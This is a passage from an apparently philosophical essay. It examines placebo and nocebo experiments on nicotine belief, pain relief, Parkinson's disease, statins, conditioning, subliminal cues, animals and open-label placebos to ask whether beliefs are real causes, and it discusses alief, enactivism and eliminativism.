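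The evidence about prediction errors is weaker. A search across the whole brain found a smaller response in the striatum when smokers heard "no nicotine". The researchers then tested two spots in the striatum chosen from an earlier study, which is a fairer test because they couldn't pick spots where the difference happened to be large. On the left, a difference of that size would turn up by chance about one time in ten, and on the right there was no reliable difference. This test didn't confirm the wider search, although Gu and colleagues say it did. The effect on behaviour was clearer, since prediction errors had less influence on the next bet after smokers heard "no nicotine" (0.16 against 0.22).

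Brain areas involved in visual attention responded equally in both cases, so the smokers don't seem to have just looked at the screen less carefully. When the cigarette had almost no nicotine, what they were told still affected their bets but made no reliable difference to how the striatum responded to the market return.

Gu and colleagues conclude that a belief can "override" the presence of nicotine. Their data suggest that what smokers were told changed how they responded to wins and losses, though the amount of nicotine was the same. But showing that the belief overrode the drug requires knowing what the drug did, and the tests they report compare one instruction with another, not nicotine with no nicotine.

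### Nicotine and craving

The smokers in that experiment had just smoked their fill, so it was poorly suited to studying craving. Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues (2016), in *Belief about Nicotine Modulates Subjective Craving and Insula Activity in Deprived Smokers*, repeated it with 24 smokers who had not smoked since midnight. They also came four times, once for each cell of the table, and completed a craving questionnaire before the cigarette and again after the scan.

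The smokers' craving fell when they smoked a nicotine cigarette and were told it contained nicotine. It didn't reliably fall when they were told a nicotine cigarette contained none, and what they were told made no difference when the cigarette had almost no nicotine. The interaction between instruction and drug was significant (F(1,23) = 7.66). Averaged over the other factor, neither instruction (F = 4.08, just short of the roughly 4.28 needed) nor nicotine (F = 1.14) had a significant effect. Changes in general mood did not account for the result.

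The scans showed differences in the insula, a brain region that monitors the state of the body. Among smokers who had nicotine and knew it, those who craved more afterwards also had more activity in part of the left insula (a correlation of 0.47). The other three conditions showed no such link. The insula also responded more strongly to the market return when smokers were told their cigarette contained nicotine, whether or not it did.

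However, the instruction no longer affected the striatum or how people bet, and those effects had been the main findings of the year before. Gu and colleagues suggest that beliefs influence different things depending on whether a smoker is craving a cigarette. That may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the simpler possibility is that one of the two experiments was misleading.

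Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, go further, citing the 2015 experiment for the claim that believing one is getting nicotine affects craving, and learning from prediction errors, more than getting it does. But only the later experiment has a result on craving, and in it the belief without the drug had no effect on craving. The 2015 experiment does show that the instruction affected learning, but it does not compare that effect with the drug's.

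Nicotine relieved craving only in people who thought they had smoked it. Realists about belief can accept this result, because a belief can be a cause even if it has its effect only in combination with something else. In the everyday account of Sydney's walk to the fridge, for example, her belief leads her there only together with her desire.

### How much nicotine people think they have had

Drugs usually have stronger effects at higher doses. Perl, Shuster and colleagues (2024), in *Nicotine-related beliefs induce dose-dependent responses in the human brain*, tested whether the same is true of beliefs about a drug. In three sessions, they gave 20 nicotine-dependent people an electronic cigarette and told them its strength was low, medium or high, although it was the same each time. According to Mount Sinai (2025), the New York hospital group where the researchers worked, participants rated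 the cigarette as stronger when they had been told it was.

The participants then played an investment game in the scanner. The stronger they had heard the cigarette was, the more active their thalamus was. The thalamus is a relay station in the middle of the brain with many nicotine receptors. It also became more closely coupled with an area at the front of the brain involved in making decisions. The striatum showed no such pattern.

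The graded response is useful because a difference between "nicotine" and "no nicotine" alone might reflect disappointment, or surprise at being given an odd cigarette. Three steps are harder to explain this way, although someone might be a little disappointed by "medium" and more so by "low". Mount Sinai stresses that there is no direct evidence that the belief changed how nicotine bound to its receptors. Because the amount of nicotine never varied, the experiment also can't show whether believing in a strong dose has as large an effect as taking one.

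Side by side, the experiments agree less than their titles suggest:

| Experiment | Participants | What the instruction changed | What it didn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 24 smokers who had just smoked | Response of the striatum to market returns; influence of returns on bets | Visual attention areas |
| 2016 | 24 smokers deprived since midnight | Craving, if there was nicotine; response of the insula to returns | Striatum; bets |
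| 2024 | 20 nicotine-dependent people | Perceived strength; activity in the thalamus | Striatum |

Each experiment found an effect in a different part of the brain. Searching the brain's many parts will usually find some effect, and with 20 or 24 people, an effect has to look large to count as significant. Xiaosi Gu also worked on all three studies. The finding about craving would be much more convincing if another laboratory had repeated it with a few hundred smokers.

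### Pain relief

Pain is the best-studied case, but researchers mostly have to rely on people's own reports of how much something hurts. A sceptic can therefore say that placebos change what people report without changing the pain.

In 1978 Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields gave a placebo to patients who were in pain after an operation, and later gave some of them naloxone. The body makes its own opioids, which relieve pain as morphine does, and naloxone blocks the receptors on which they act. According to *Naltrexone during pain conditioning*, patients whom the placebo had helped reported more pain after naloxone, though some of the relief remained. It is hard to see why blocking opioids would have this effect if the patients had only reported relief to be polite.

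Some researchers have since confirmed that naloxone blocks part of the relief, while others have found that it makes no difference. Surgery can also cause the body to release opioids without any placebo, so naloxone might have increased the patients' pain for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. The results most likely conflict because placebo relief depends on opioids in some circumstances and on something else in others.

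Researchers can also test the effect of belief without a placebo, by giving people a real painkiller either openly or through a drip that starts without their knowledge. Any difference between the two must come from knowing about the drug. In 2011 Ulrike Bingel and colleagues applied painful heat to 22 volunteers and gave them remifentanil, a strong opioid. On a scale from 0 to 100, the volunteers' average pain rating fell from 66 before the drug to 55 while it was running secretly. When the researchers announced that the infusion was starting, the rating fell to 39, although the dose had not changed. When they falsely said that the infusion had stopped, the rating rose to 64.

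Knowing they were getting the drug more than doubled people's relief, from 11 points to 27, and thinking it had stopped removed nearly all of that relief. Activity in brain regions that track pain intensity changed accordingly. As with craving, a real drug did very little for people who thought they weren't getting it.

### Dopamine and Parkinson's disease

In Parkinson's disease, cells that supply the striatum with dopamine die, and patients find it increasingly hard to move. A team at the University of British Columbia reported in *Expectation and dopamine release* (2001) that a placebo could make the damaged system release more dopamine. They injected patients with radioactive raclopride, which attaches to the same receptors as dopamine. More dopamine leaves fewer receptors free for raclopride, so a scan showing less attached raclopride indicates that dopamine has increased.

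The researchers describe the dopamine release as substantial, which is striking because the placebo seems to have produced the chemical that the patients lacked. Yet only six patients received the placebo, as BioCentury's *Parkinson's placebo effect* reported at the time. Scientific American's *Parkinson's Patients Feel the Placebo Effect* adds that the placebo did not make the real drug work better. The researchers suggested that this was because, in some patients, most of the drug's benefit might itself be a placebo effect.

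In a later experiment on learning, Tor Wager and his colleagues asked 18 patients to play a computer game in which they could win or lose money, once without medication, once with it and once with a placebo. Pharmacy Times reported that the placebo improved learning from rewards, but that neither the placebo nor the medication helped patients learn to avoid losses. The placebo therefore had the same selective effect as the drug, which would be odd if it had only improved patients' mood or made them try harder.

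*Placebo Effects in Neurological Diseases* reports that about 16% of Parkinson's patients given a placebo across several trials had a placebo response, meaning that their movement score improved by at least half or that they improved by two points on two separate items. Parkinson's symptoms vary from day to day, so some of these patients would probably have met this standard without taking anything.

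Dopamine doesn't seem to be a general mechanism for placebo effects. In *Dopamine has no direct causal role in the formation of treatment expectations*, Kunkel, Asan and colleagues (2024) used drugs that act on dopamine in opposite ways and concluded that it plays no direct part in placebo pain relief.

Raclopride scans can also miss effects. In *Investigating expectation and reward in human opioid addiction*, a study of ten people, neither expecting heroin nor receiving 50 mg of it changed the scans. Since even the drug made no difference, the experiment is weak evidence about whether expectation matters.

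### Nocebo effects

Patients who take a placebo in a drug trial often report side effects, and these tend to be those of the drug they might have been taking. Colloca (2023), in *The Nocebo Effect*, describes a review of 143 antidepressant trials with 12,742 patients. Patients on placebo reported more dry mouth, drowsiness and constipation in trials of the older tricyclic drugs, which are known for these problems, than in trials of newer antidepressants. The placebos were inert in both kinds of trial, so their ingredients can't explain the difference.

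This is interesting for a realist because the symptoms match what people were worried about. General anxiety would not predict constipation in one trial and a different symptom in another. However, researchers who expect a certain side effect may ask about it more often, and Colloca reports that systematic questioning turned up more complaints.

Complaints about a drug can also rise sharply without any change in the drug itself. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, moved production from Canada to Germany. The new tablets had the same active ingredient but looked and tasted different. People in New Zealand had reported 14 side effects in the previous 30 years, and they reported more than 1,400 in the next 18 months. Some of them may have felt worse because they distrusted the new tablets. Others may have had symptoms all along and only now blamed the tablets, in which case only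 their beliefs about the symptoms changed.

The best evidence comes from research on statins, which lower cholesterol. Many people stop taking them because of muscle pain. Colloca describes a trial of 10,180 patients in which those taking atorvastatin, a statin, reported no more muscle complaints than those taking a placebo, as long as nobody knew who was taking which. In a later phase, when patients and their doctors knew, those taking the statin reported more muscle complaints than those who weren't. But patients were no longer assigned at random in that phase, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

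SAMSON, a trial that Frances Wood and colleagues published in 2020, avoided this problem and also had a no-treatment condition. The researchers recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Over a year, each spent four months on atorvastatin, four on a placebo and four without tablets, in random order, and scored their symptoms every day from 0 to 100. The average was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The placebo therefore added 7.4 points and the statin 8.3, so about nine-tenths of the increase on the statin came from taking a tablet rather than from the drug itself.

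The SAMSON participants had already had a bad experience with statins, so the proportion may be different in other patients. They also knew which months were free of tablets. Still, SAMSON is a better guide to what a nocebo can do than trials that only count complaints in the placebo group. It also raises the question of whether "belief" is the right word. Participants didn't know whether a tablet was a statin, and a reasonable participant's credence that it was one would have been about 0.5. Suspecting that the tablet might hurt them seems to have been enough to cause symptoms.

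### The size of placebo effects

Most of the experiments so far are small, and researchers looked for placebo effects where they were likely to find them. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche, of the Nordic Cochrane Centre, instead collected every randomised trial they could find that compared a placebo with no treatment. Their first review, in 2001, caused a stir because they found little sign that placebos had important effects in general.

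By 2010 researchers had compared placebo with no treatment in 202 trials of 60 conditions. When they measured the outcome on a scale, patients on placebo did better than untreated patients by 0.23 standard deviations on average. A typical patient on placebo therefore did better than about 59% of untreated patients, where 50% would mean no effect. For pain the difference was 0.28 standard deviations. If pain scores have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, that is 7 points, which many patients would hardly notice.

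Even these figures may be too high. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche found larger effects in small trials than in large ones, a common sign of publication bias. Small trials give uncertain results, and if researchers and journals don't publish the ones that find nothing, the published ones will exaggerate the effect. The researchers also found larger effects when the outcome depended on the patient's own report or cooperation. They accepted that placebos can influence pain and nausea, but thought it difficult to tell real relief from biased reporting.

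Critics objected that an average over 60 conditions is not very informative, since nobody expects a sugar pill to work equally well for all of them. A better objection is that people in clinical trials usually know they may be getting a placebo, whereas volunteers in placebo experiments are often led to believe they are getting a powerful painkiller. In 2002 Lene Vase, Joseph Riley and Donald Price compared the two settings. The average effect on pain was 0.15 standard deviations in clinical trials and 0.95 in placebo experiments.

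This is roughly what one would expect if belief is what matters, because the volunteers had much more reason to be confident. It isn't decisive, since the experiments also tended to be small and to use brief pain in healthy people, and they often trained volunteers beforehand by secretly turning down the pain. But it means the modest average in clinical trials is a poor estimate of what a confident belief can do.

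The size of a placebo effect also looks different when compared with the effect of treatment. *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?* (Howick, Friedemann and colleagues, 2013) used the same trials to compare the benefit of placebo over no treatment with the benefit of treatment over placebo. It found no clear difference between the two for outcomes measured on a scale, partly because many treatments have small effects, but treatments did better when the outcome was a simple yes or no.

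The size of the placebo effect seems to depend more on the kind of outcome researchers measure than on the illness they study. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* is a reanalysis of 26 of Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche's trials that measured something in the body outside the brain. Overall, the effect was 0.11 standard deviations and not statistically significant. In the 20 trials with a physical measure, such as blood pressure or lung function, placebo improved the outcome by 0.22 standard deviations. In the six with a biochemical measure, such as the level of a substance in the blood, patients on placebo did slightly worse than untreated patients (−0.17).

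The pattern fits the experiments on pain, craving and Parkinson's disease, although it comes from only six trials and some of the physical measures depend on effort, such as how hard a patient blows into a tube. What people think about a treatment can change how they feel and how their brains handle pain and reward. Through the brain, it may also affect movement, breathing and blood pressure, but there is very little evidence that it can lower cholesterol.

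## Is it belief, or something simpler, that produces placebo effects?

Thomas Luparello and colleagues asked people with asthma to inhale a mist of salt water and told them that it contained an allergen. The airways of nearly half of them narrowed. When these people inhaled the same mist again, but heard that it was a medicine, their airways opened. The mist had not changed, so the difference seems to have come from what they thought they were breathing in. A realist can build an argument on experiments like this:

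1. Experimenters give people the same substance but tell them different things about it.
2. People's symptoms differ as a result.
3. The difference fits the content of what they heard. "Allergen" makes them worse and "medicine" makes them better.
4. The words can have this effect only by putting the listeners into a state with that content.
5. A state in which someone takes what she has heard to be true is a belief.
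6. So beliefs exist, and they cause changes in the body.

The evidence for the first two steps is good for pain, and patchier for most other conditions. For the third step, the best evidence may be an experiment that Stewart-Williams (2004), in *The Placebo Puzzle*, describes. Researchers put a placebo anaesthetic on one of each participant's index fingers and then hurt both fingers equally. Only the treated finger hurt less. If the cream had worked by calming people down, it should have helped both fingers. (Someone who wanted to please the researchers would also have reported relief in only one finger, so the experiment doesn't rule that out.)

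The effect can also vary with how sure people are. In 2001, Antonella Pollo and colleagues gave patients a salt-water drip after chest surgery and let them ask for the opioid buprenorphine whenever they wanted it. Patients told that the drip was either a powerful painkiller or a placebo asked for 20.8% less buprenorphine over three days than patients told nothing about pain relief. Those told it was definitely a powerful painkiller asked for 33.8% less. Some of them may have hurt just as much but put off asking because they thought they already had a strong drug. In that case, their belief guided their actions in the ordinary way, as Sydney's does when she walks to the fridge.

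### What an instruction changes

James Woodward, who defended folk psychology with Horgan in 1985, later developed an account of causation that helps with the remaining steps. On this interventionist account, X causes Y if changing X, while holding fixed everything else that could affect Y, would change Y. A falling barometer doesn't cause the storm that follows, because pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain. Whatever we do to change X must also affect Y only through X. Otherwise we might credit X with the effect of something else we changed at the same time.

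By choosing at random what to tell each person, experimenters can show that the instruction affects the outcome, but it is harder to show that the belief does. Telling a patient that she is getting a strong painkiller may also cheer her up, take her mind off the wound, or make her reluctant to complain. Her belief is the cause only if at least some of the instruction's effect goes through it.

One way to test whether belief produces placebo effects is to induce the same belief in different ways. According to the review *The Underestimated Significance of Conditioning in Placebo Hypoalgesia and Nocebo Hyperalgesia* (2018), people can acquire placebo and nocebo responses by hearing about a treatment, trying it, or watching it apparently work on someone else. A realist about belief would expect this, because people form beliefs in all three ways. But each method might also work through its own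 mechanism.

Stewart-Williams sets out the belief account, which psychologists call expectancy theory, as a short piece of reasoning. A person starts with a conditional expectation, such as "If I take this drug, my pain will ease". When she takes what she thinks is the drug, she concludes that her pain will ease, and this belief eases it. Stewart-Williams thinks most placebo effects in humans work like this. A few may need only a learned link between two events.

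### Conditioning and expectation

Ivan Pavlov repeatedly rang a bell before feeding his dogs, and eventually they salivated at the sound alone. Tablets might acquire their effects through the same kind of learning, called classical conditioning. Someone who has often taken aspirin has repeatedly swallowed a white tablet shortly before her headache eased, so swallowing a white tablet may now be enough to trigger some of the relief. She needn't believe anything about the tablet for this to happen, just as she needs no belief about lemons for her mouth to water at one.

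In 2003 the neuroscientist Fabrizio Benedetti and his team compared the effects of conditioning with the effects of what people were told. They stopped the blood flow to volunteers' arms, had them squeeze a hand exerciser, and timed how long they could bear the pain. Some volunteers received the painkiller ketorolac on two successive days and an injection of salt water on the third. Those told that the salt water was ketorolac held out longer than usual, and the effect was larger than in people who had only been told that salt water was a painkiller. Those told that it was a drug that increases pain gave up sooner than they did with no injection.

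The team then did the same with hormones. Sumatriptan, a migraine drug, makes the body release more growth hormone and less cortisol. Telling volunteers that a salt-water injection would raise or lower one of these hormones did not change its level. But after two days of sumatriptan, salt water raised growth hormone and lowered cortisol as the drug had done, even in people who had been told to expect the opposite.

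The pain results support the realist. Both groups had received the same earlier injections, so if the needle had simply come to trigger relief, it should have done so in both. Instead, the earlier injections helped only when people thought they were getting the same drug again, as if they had reasoned that because the drug worked yesterday, the same drug would work today.

The hormone results count against a realist who wants to use every placebo effect as evidence that beliefs are real. The volunteers who were told that their growth hormone would fall presumably believed it, but it rose. Benedetti and his team concluded that expectation produces placebo effects on conscious processes, such as pain and movement, while conditioning produces those on unconscious processes, such as hormone release.

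That division may be too simple. *The Placebo Effect in Medicine and Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, cites a Yale experiment in which people drank a milkshake they believed was either high or low in calories. Their levels of ghrelin, a hormone involved in hunger, depended on what they believed about the shake rather than on what was in it. A possible explanation is that people know what it feels like to fill up on a rich milkshake, but hardly anyone knows what a rise in growth hormone feels like. A belief may need some link to past experience before the body can respond to it.

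Placebo effects produced by conditioning may still depend on belief. Montgomery and Kirsch (1997), in *Classical conditioning and the placebo effect*, repeatedly paired a placebo with reduced pain, but gave some participants information that should have stopped them from crediting the placebo. They also asked participants how much relief they expected. The pairings increased the placebo effect, but this increase disappeared once the researchers controlled for expectations. On its own this is not very strong evidence, since some other trait, such as optimism, may influence both a person's expectations and her pain ratings.

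Their other two results are more convincing. The information reversed the effect of the pairings, both on what people expected and on how much pain they reported. The placebo effect also grew over ten further trials in which the researchers no longer reduced the pain, although a conditioned response normally fades when the pairing stops. Someone who feels less pain each time she uses a treatment because she thinks it works would naturally become more confident in it.

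Other findings suggest that something simpler than belief can produce placebo effects. In *Classical conditioning without verbal suggestions elicits placebo analgesia and nocebo hyperalgesia*, Bąbel, Bajcar and colleagues (2017) gave 42 volunteers 96 electric shocks, each after an orange or a blue light. They didn't explain the lights, but one colour came before weaker shocks in the placebo group and before stronger shocks in the nocebo group. When the shocks after both colours were equally strong, that colour still made them hurt less in the placebo group and more in the nocebo group. How much pain people said they expected did not predict the size of the effect. But with only 42 people split into three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real connection between the two.

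Benedetti's earlier work on breathing is harder for expectancy theory to explain. Buprenorphine relieves pain but also slows breathing. Ongaro and Ward (2017), in *An enactive account of placebo effects*, describe how patients who had received buprenorphine several times breathed more weakly after a placebo that they thought was the same drug. They hadn't noticed this side effect of the real drug, so they had no reason to expect it from the placebo. They may well have believed that they were getting buprenorphine, but that belief didn't include any effect on breathing.

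Conditioning and expectation are only partly rival explanations of placebo effects. Stewart-Williams and Podd hold that expectancy explains part of how placebo effects come about, and that conditioning procedures are one of several things that shape these effects. Pairing a pill with relief is a procedure, and the person who goes through it might form a belief, a simpler association, or both.

### Faces too brief to see

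If a placebo effect doesn't depend on belief, it might occur when people don't know what triggers it. Karin Jensen and her colleagues tested this in 2012 with 40 volunteers. According to Harvard Medical School's *Placebo goes beyond consciousness*, they applied heat to the volunteers' arms while showing them pictures of faces. One face came with mild pain and another with severe pain. Later, every face came with the same moderate heat, but the volunteers felt more pain with the "high-pain" face and less with the "low-pain" one.

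A second group saw the faces in the test for only 12 milliseconds before another image covered them. According to the Mail & Guardian, nobody in this group knew which face had appeared. The faces still affected their ratings, but less than they affected the ratings of people who saw them properly. The second group's average ratings were 25 out of 100 with the low-pain face and 44 with the high-pain one, compared with 19 and 53 for the others. The newspaper wrongly reported that the effect was the same in both groups.

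A realist can accept this result fairly easily. The volunteers had seen the faces clearly during training and could have formed the belief that one of them meant severe pain. In the test, a glimpse too brief to notice might have activated this standing belief. Folk psychology allows that people can be reminded of something without knowing what reminded them.

But in 2015 Jensen's team found the same effect in people who had also been shown the faces too briefly to notice during the training, and so could not have formed a conscious belief about them. Jensen told Scientific American's *Subliminal Messages Influence Our Experience of Pain* that "pain responses are shaped by expectations we may not be aware of". Stewart-Williams objects to this use of "expectation". Researchers measure expectations by asking people about them, which would miss unconscious ones, and a theory that can always appeal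 to an unconscious expectation would be hard to refute.

Both sides should be careful with such evidence. *Not seeing or feeling is still believing* (2015) tested cues that people had learned from their own pain or by watching others. Cues shown too briefly to see still changed pain ratings, but less than visible cues did. The review *Learning by observing* (2024) found two studies that tested hidden cues after people had learned by watching others. In one, the hidden cues produced a reliable placebo effect but no reliable nocebo effect, and in the other they produced neither. Visible cues worked in both studies. Being aware of a cue seems to increase its effect, and the realist can attribute the increase to belief.

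### Placebo effects in animals

In 1962 Richard Herrnstein gave rats sweetened milk together with scopolamine, a drug that made them press a lever less often. Eventually the milk alone slowed their pressing. Robert Ader and Nicholas Cohen later paired a saccharin drink with a drug that suppresses the immune system, and found that the drink alone then suppressed the rats' immune systems, although no rat can have believed that it would.

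A 2024 experiment by Chong Chen and colleagues more closely resembled pain relief in humans. They put mice in a box with two connected chambers, one with a painfully hot floor and one with a comfortably warm floor. Over several days the mice learned to go to the second chamber for relief. The researchers then made both floors equally hot. The mice still preferred the second chamber, and while there they did less paw-licking and jumping than untrained mice, as though the floor hurt less.

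The team traced this effect to neurons that run from the anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, to the pons in the brainstem. Switching these neurons off removed the relief, and switching them on relieved pain in mice that hadn't learned to expect relief. By the interventionist test, activity in this pathway is a cause of the relief.

These experiments show that something like a placebo effect can occur without language. Whether it can occur without belief depends on whether a mouse can believe that the next room is cooler, and the answer differs between rival theories of belief. Even if mice have no beliefs, human placebo effects might still sometimes involve them, because the same response can have different causes. A person can pull a hand away from a flame by reflex, or because someone has warned them that the flame is about to get hotter.

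### Open-label placebos

The fifth step of the argument is that people take what they have heard to be true. In most placebo experiments, they hear something false. In 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome either no treatment or pills that they truthfully described as inert, like sugar pills. After three weeks, 59% of those taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those given no treatment.

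The patients in this experiment felt better even though they knew that the pills contained no drug. Their improvement may still have depended on a belief, because the researchers had told them that placebos can be powerful, that the body may respond to them automatically, and that it was important to take the pills faithfully. A patient could consistently believe both that the pill was inert and that it would help her, and the second belief might have produced the effect.

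Ho (2024), in *New theory of placebos reframes mind-body problem*, doubts that even this belief is necessary. In a few studies, people who took open-label placebos often didn't believe in them but still improved. Ho suggests that the ritual of swallowing a pill or seeing a doctor can be enough. If the improvement was a real placebo effect, this would be a serious problem for the argument. But that is hard to establish, because disappointment and politeness can distort these trials, as they can other trials with an untreated group.

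In 2025 Johannes Fendel and colleagues combined 60 randomised trials of open-label placebos. People who took them did better than the comparison groups by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. The difference was 0.39 for self-reported outcomes but only 0.09 for outcomes that researchers could measure independently. Much of the effect may therefore lie in how people describe their symptoms, although for irritable bowel syndrome and pain, the patient's description is what doctors care about.

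Two experiments help to separate the effect of the pill from the effect of what people hear about it. In 2021 Anthony Lembo and colleagues compared open-label placebos with ordinary ones, given to patients who knew they might be getting either a placebo or peppermint oil. On a 500-point scale, symptoms fell by about 91 points with the open-label pills, 100 with the ordinary ones and 52 with no pills. The gap between the two placebos was not statistically reliable, so it made little difference whether patients thought the pill might contain something active.

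In an earlier study, Cosima Locher and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a placebo cream, told them it was a placebo, and then applied painful heat. Volunteers who also heard why a placebo might work rated the heat as less intense and less unpleasant than those who didn't, though the explanation didn't change how much heat they could stand. This suggests that believing in the treatment matters. But Fendel and colleagues did not find larger effects in trials that gave patients more encouraging explanations. Neither realists about belief nor their opponents can yet say with much confidence whether open-label placebos work through belief.

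### Aliefs

Visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe that it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, yet many tremble. The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the term "alief" for the kind of state that makes them tremble. An alief automatically associates a representation with a feeling and a readiness to act, and it can conflict with what the person believes. Here it links the sight of the drop with fear and an urge to get back.

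Matthew Haug proposed in 2011 that aliefs produce placebo effects. Haug's reasons, as Ongaro and Ward present them, turn on three differences between beliefs and whatever state produces these effects:

- People can usually become aware of what they believe, but some placebo effects, such as the weaker breathing after buprenorphine, depend on information that people can't report.
- People use their beliefs in reasoning, but the state behind a placebo effect can be cut off from the rest of what they think. A patient might know that a pill is inert and still respond to it.
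- A belief normally causes behaviour only together with a desire. A placebo seems to change the body without any desire playing a part.

The first reason is good for the cases it covers. The third is weaker than it looks, because beliefs have always had unplanned effects on the body. A person who reads that she has failed an exam may feel sick at once. Folk psychology easily explains this by her new belief, together with her desire to pass.

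The second reason fails for the best-studied placebo effects, which respond to what people learn. People on the walkway still tremble after being told that the glass is safe. If Benedetti's volunteers had only had an alief linking the injection with relief, it should also have survived the news that this injection would increase pain. Instead, they could bear less pain than before. The growth hormone results look much more like alief, since two days of sumatriptan had the same effect whatever people were told afterwards. So Haug may be right about hormones but wrong about most pain relief.

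Ongaro and Ward instead object that the word "alief" names the puzzle without solving it. Expecting or alieving that Elvis will walk into the room doesn't bring him in, so they ask why expecting or alieving that one's pain will ease should make it ease. They ask the same question about belief, since sincerely believing that a severed limb will grow back doesn't make it grow back.

The brain has pathways that reduce pain but none that control Elvis or regrow limbs, which answers this question at least in outline. Ho similarly notes that placebos can't make the body produce insulin in someone who has lost her pancreas. A realist needs to hold only that beliefs cause what the nervous system enables them to cause, just as Sydney's belief moves her legs but not the fridge.

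### Meaning and the enactive account

The anthropologist Daniel Moerman prefers the term "meaning response". An inert pill can't do anything, so he thinks the benefit must come from what the treatment means to the patient. To show how strange placebo effects seem if we ignore meaning, he imagines secretly giving some mechanics dummy wrenches, which nobody would expect to tighten any nuts.

The meaning of a treatment appears to matter in ways that patients may never think about. Branded placebos work better than unbranded ones, and placebo injections relieve migraine better than placebo pills do. Sedatives tend to work best if they are blue, but in a 1970 experiment blue placebo pills tended to keep Italian men awake, though not Italian women. Moerman suggests that this was because the national football team plays in blue, but he thought of this explanation after the result was known, and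 a similar one could probably be found for most colours in most countries.

A realist can agree that meaning matters and ask how it affects the body. The colour of a pill means nothing to someone who can't see it, and an instruction means nothing to someone who doesn't know the language. So something in the patient must take in the meaning, but it doesn't have to be a belief. Blue can excite an Italian football supporter even if he doesn't believe that blue pills are exciting. Moerman's examples are therefore good evidence that people's inner states respond to what things mean, but much weaker evidence about which kind of state does this.

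Ongaro and Ward think placebo effects seem mysterious only because people imagine the mind as separate from the body it is supposed to influence. They prefer enactivism, which treats thinking as part of how a whole organism deals with its surroundings. Their simplest example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar, which has significance for the bacterium because it keeps it alive. In people, a history of dealing with others also gives significance to white coats, syringes and pills.

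On this account, illness draws a person's attention to her body as an obstacle, and a placebo shifts it back to what she can do. Ongaro and Ward compare Oliver, who has Parkinson's disease, with Olivia, who feels awkward at smart parties until she can afford the right dress. Once she has the dress, Olivia talks easily to the other guests without thinking about what she is wearing. After a placebo, Oliver moves more freely because he attends less to his stiffness and more to his surroundings. Nobody finds Olivia's case mysterious, so Ongaro and Ward think we shouldn't find Oliver's mysterious either.

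The account fits Olivia well, and it may fit some patients, but it explains laboratory pain less well. Volunteers in these experiments have to pay attention to their pain to rate it, and it still eases. It's also unclear why a shift of attention towards the world would ease pain in one index finger and not the other. Ongaro and Ward acknowledge that they haven't explained why a particular shift of attention causes a particular bodily change, and that they aim only to make such effects intelligible in general.

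They also say that Oliver takes his new situation to offer healing, which sounds very much like a belief. They reply that this attitude is a bodily habit, more than a conditioned response but less than a belief he could state and reason from. If so, they and the realist disagree about Oliver partly because they disagree about how much of belief's role a state has to fill to count as a belief. The same question arose about delusions.

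### What can an eliminativist say?

An eliminativist can point out that no experimenter has ever changed a belief directly. Gu and colleagues told smokers different things about their cigarettes and compared the results. They varied what they said, and "belief" is their name for whatever came between the statement and the result. Neuroscientists can describe that intermediate process in their own terms, and Chen and colleagues have begun to do so for mice. If switching a set of neurons on or off controls the relief, the eliminativist can ask whether explaining it still requires a belief.

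The answer depends on whether the neural account replaces the belief or describes it. Finding out what something is made of, as with light, doesn't show that it doesn't exist. If the neurons become active because someone has heard that a drug works, make her expect relief, and affect what she says and does, they look like part of what a belief is made of. The eliminativist has to show that they lack either the content or the causal role of a belief, and finding the neurons doesn't show this.

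Interventionism also suggests a way to test whether content matters. Experimenters could change the content of an instruction while keeping its form almost the same, as in "this will ease your pain" and "this won't ease your pain". They could also keep the content and change the form, by using speech, a printed label or another language. If people's pain changes with the content but not with the form, then the content makes the difference. A description of which neurons the sounds or letters excited would include many details that made no difference. Placebo researchers have mostly tested changes in content. A sceptic about content could still say that the pain depends on inner structures that the different forms of the instruction produce, but would face the earlier difficulty of saying what those structures have in common.

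The findings differ a good deal in what they require:

| Finding | What the researchers changed | Does it need a state with content? | Does it need belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water after ketorolac relieves or worsens pain | What volunteers heard about the injection | Yes, since opposite statements had opposite effects | Probably |
| Placebo cream relieves pain in one finger | Which finger got the cream | Yes, since the relief was only where people expected it | Probably, if the reports are accurate |
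| Salt water after sumatriptan raises growth hormone | Whether volunteers had previously received the drug | No | No, since it happened whatever they were told |
| Faces too brief to see change pain | Which face appeared | Perhaps, though a learned association may be enough | No |
| Mice feel less pain in the "cool" chamber | Whether the mice had been trained | Perhaps, if anticipating relief counts | Only if mice have beliefs |
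| Open-label placebos relieve symptoms | Whether patients got pills | Not clearly | Not clearly |

The first two rows support the realist, but they cover only one of the effects that beliefs are supposed to have. To show that the state which eases pain is a belief, researchers would have to show that it has other effects too. For example, someone who thinks she has taken a strong opioid should be less willing to drive home and should warn a friend about side effects, and both should change if she learns that it was salt water. Pollo's surgical patients provided a little of this evidence when they asked for less of the real drug. If a person's pain, plans and advice all changed together when she learned the truth, an eliminativist would need some other single state to explain all three.

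## Do different measures of belief agree with one another?

Scientists often decide whether something is real by checking whether different ways of detecting it give the same result. Checking whether a patient's pain, plans and advice all point to the same belief is one example. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls a thing "robust" if independent methods give the same result about it. Jenson (2015) argues in *The Belief Illusion* that belief fails this test, because what people say often points to one belief and what they do points to another.

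### Robustness and fragility

At the start of the twentieth century, scientists still disagreed about whether molecules existed. The physicist Jean Perrin argued that they did, using estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of any substance (a mole of water is about 18 grams). He calculated it from how tiny particles in a liquid were distributed at different heights, and in two more ways from their random motion. Other methods used radioactive decay, X-rays, the radiation from hot bodies and electrochemistry. Perrin counted thirteen methods in all, and they gave practically the same number. Any of them could have been wrong, but for different reasons, so their agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were no molecules.

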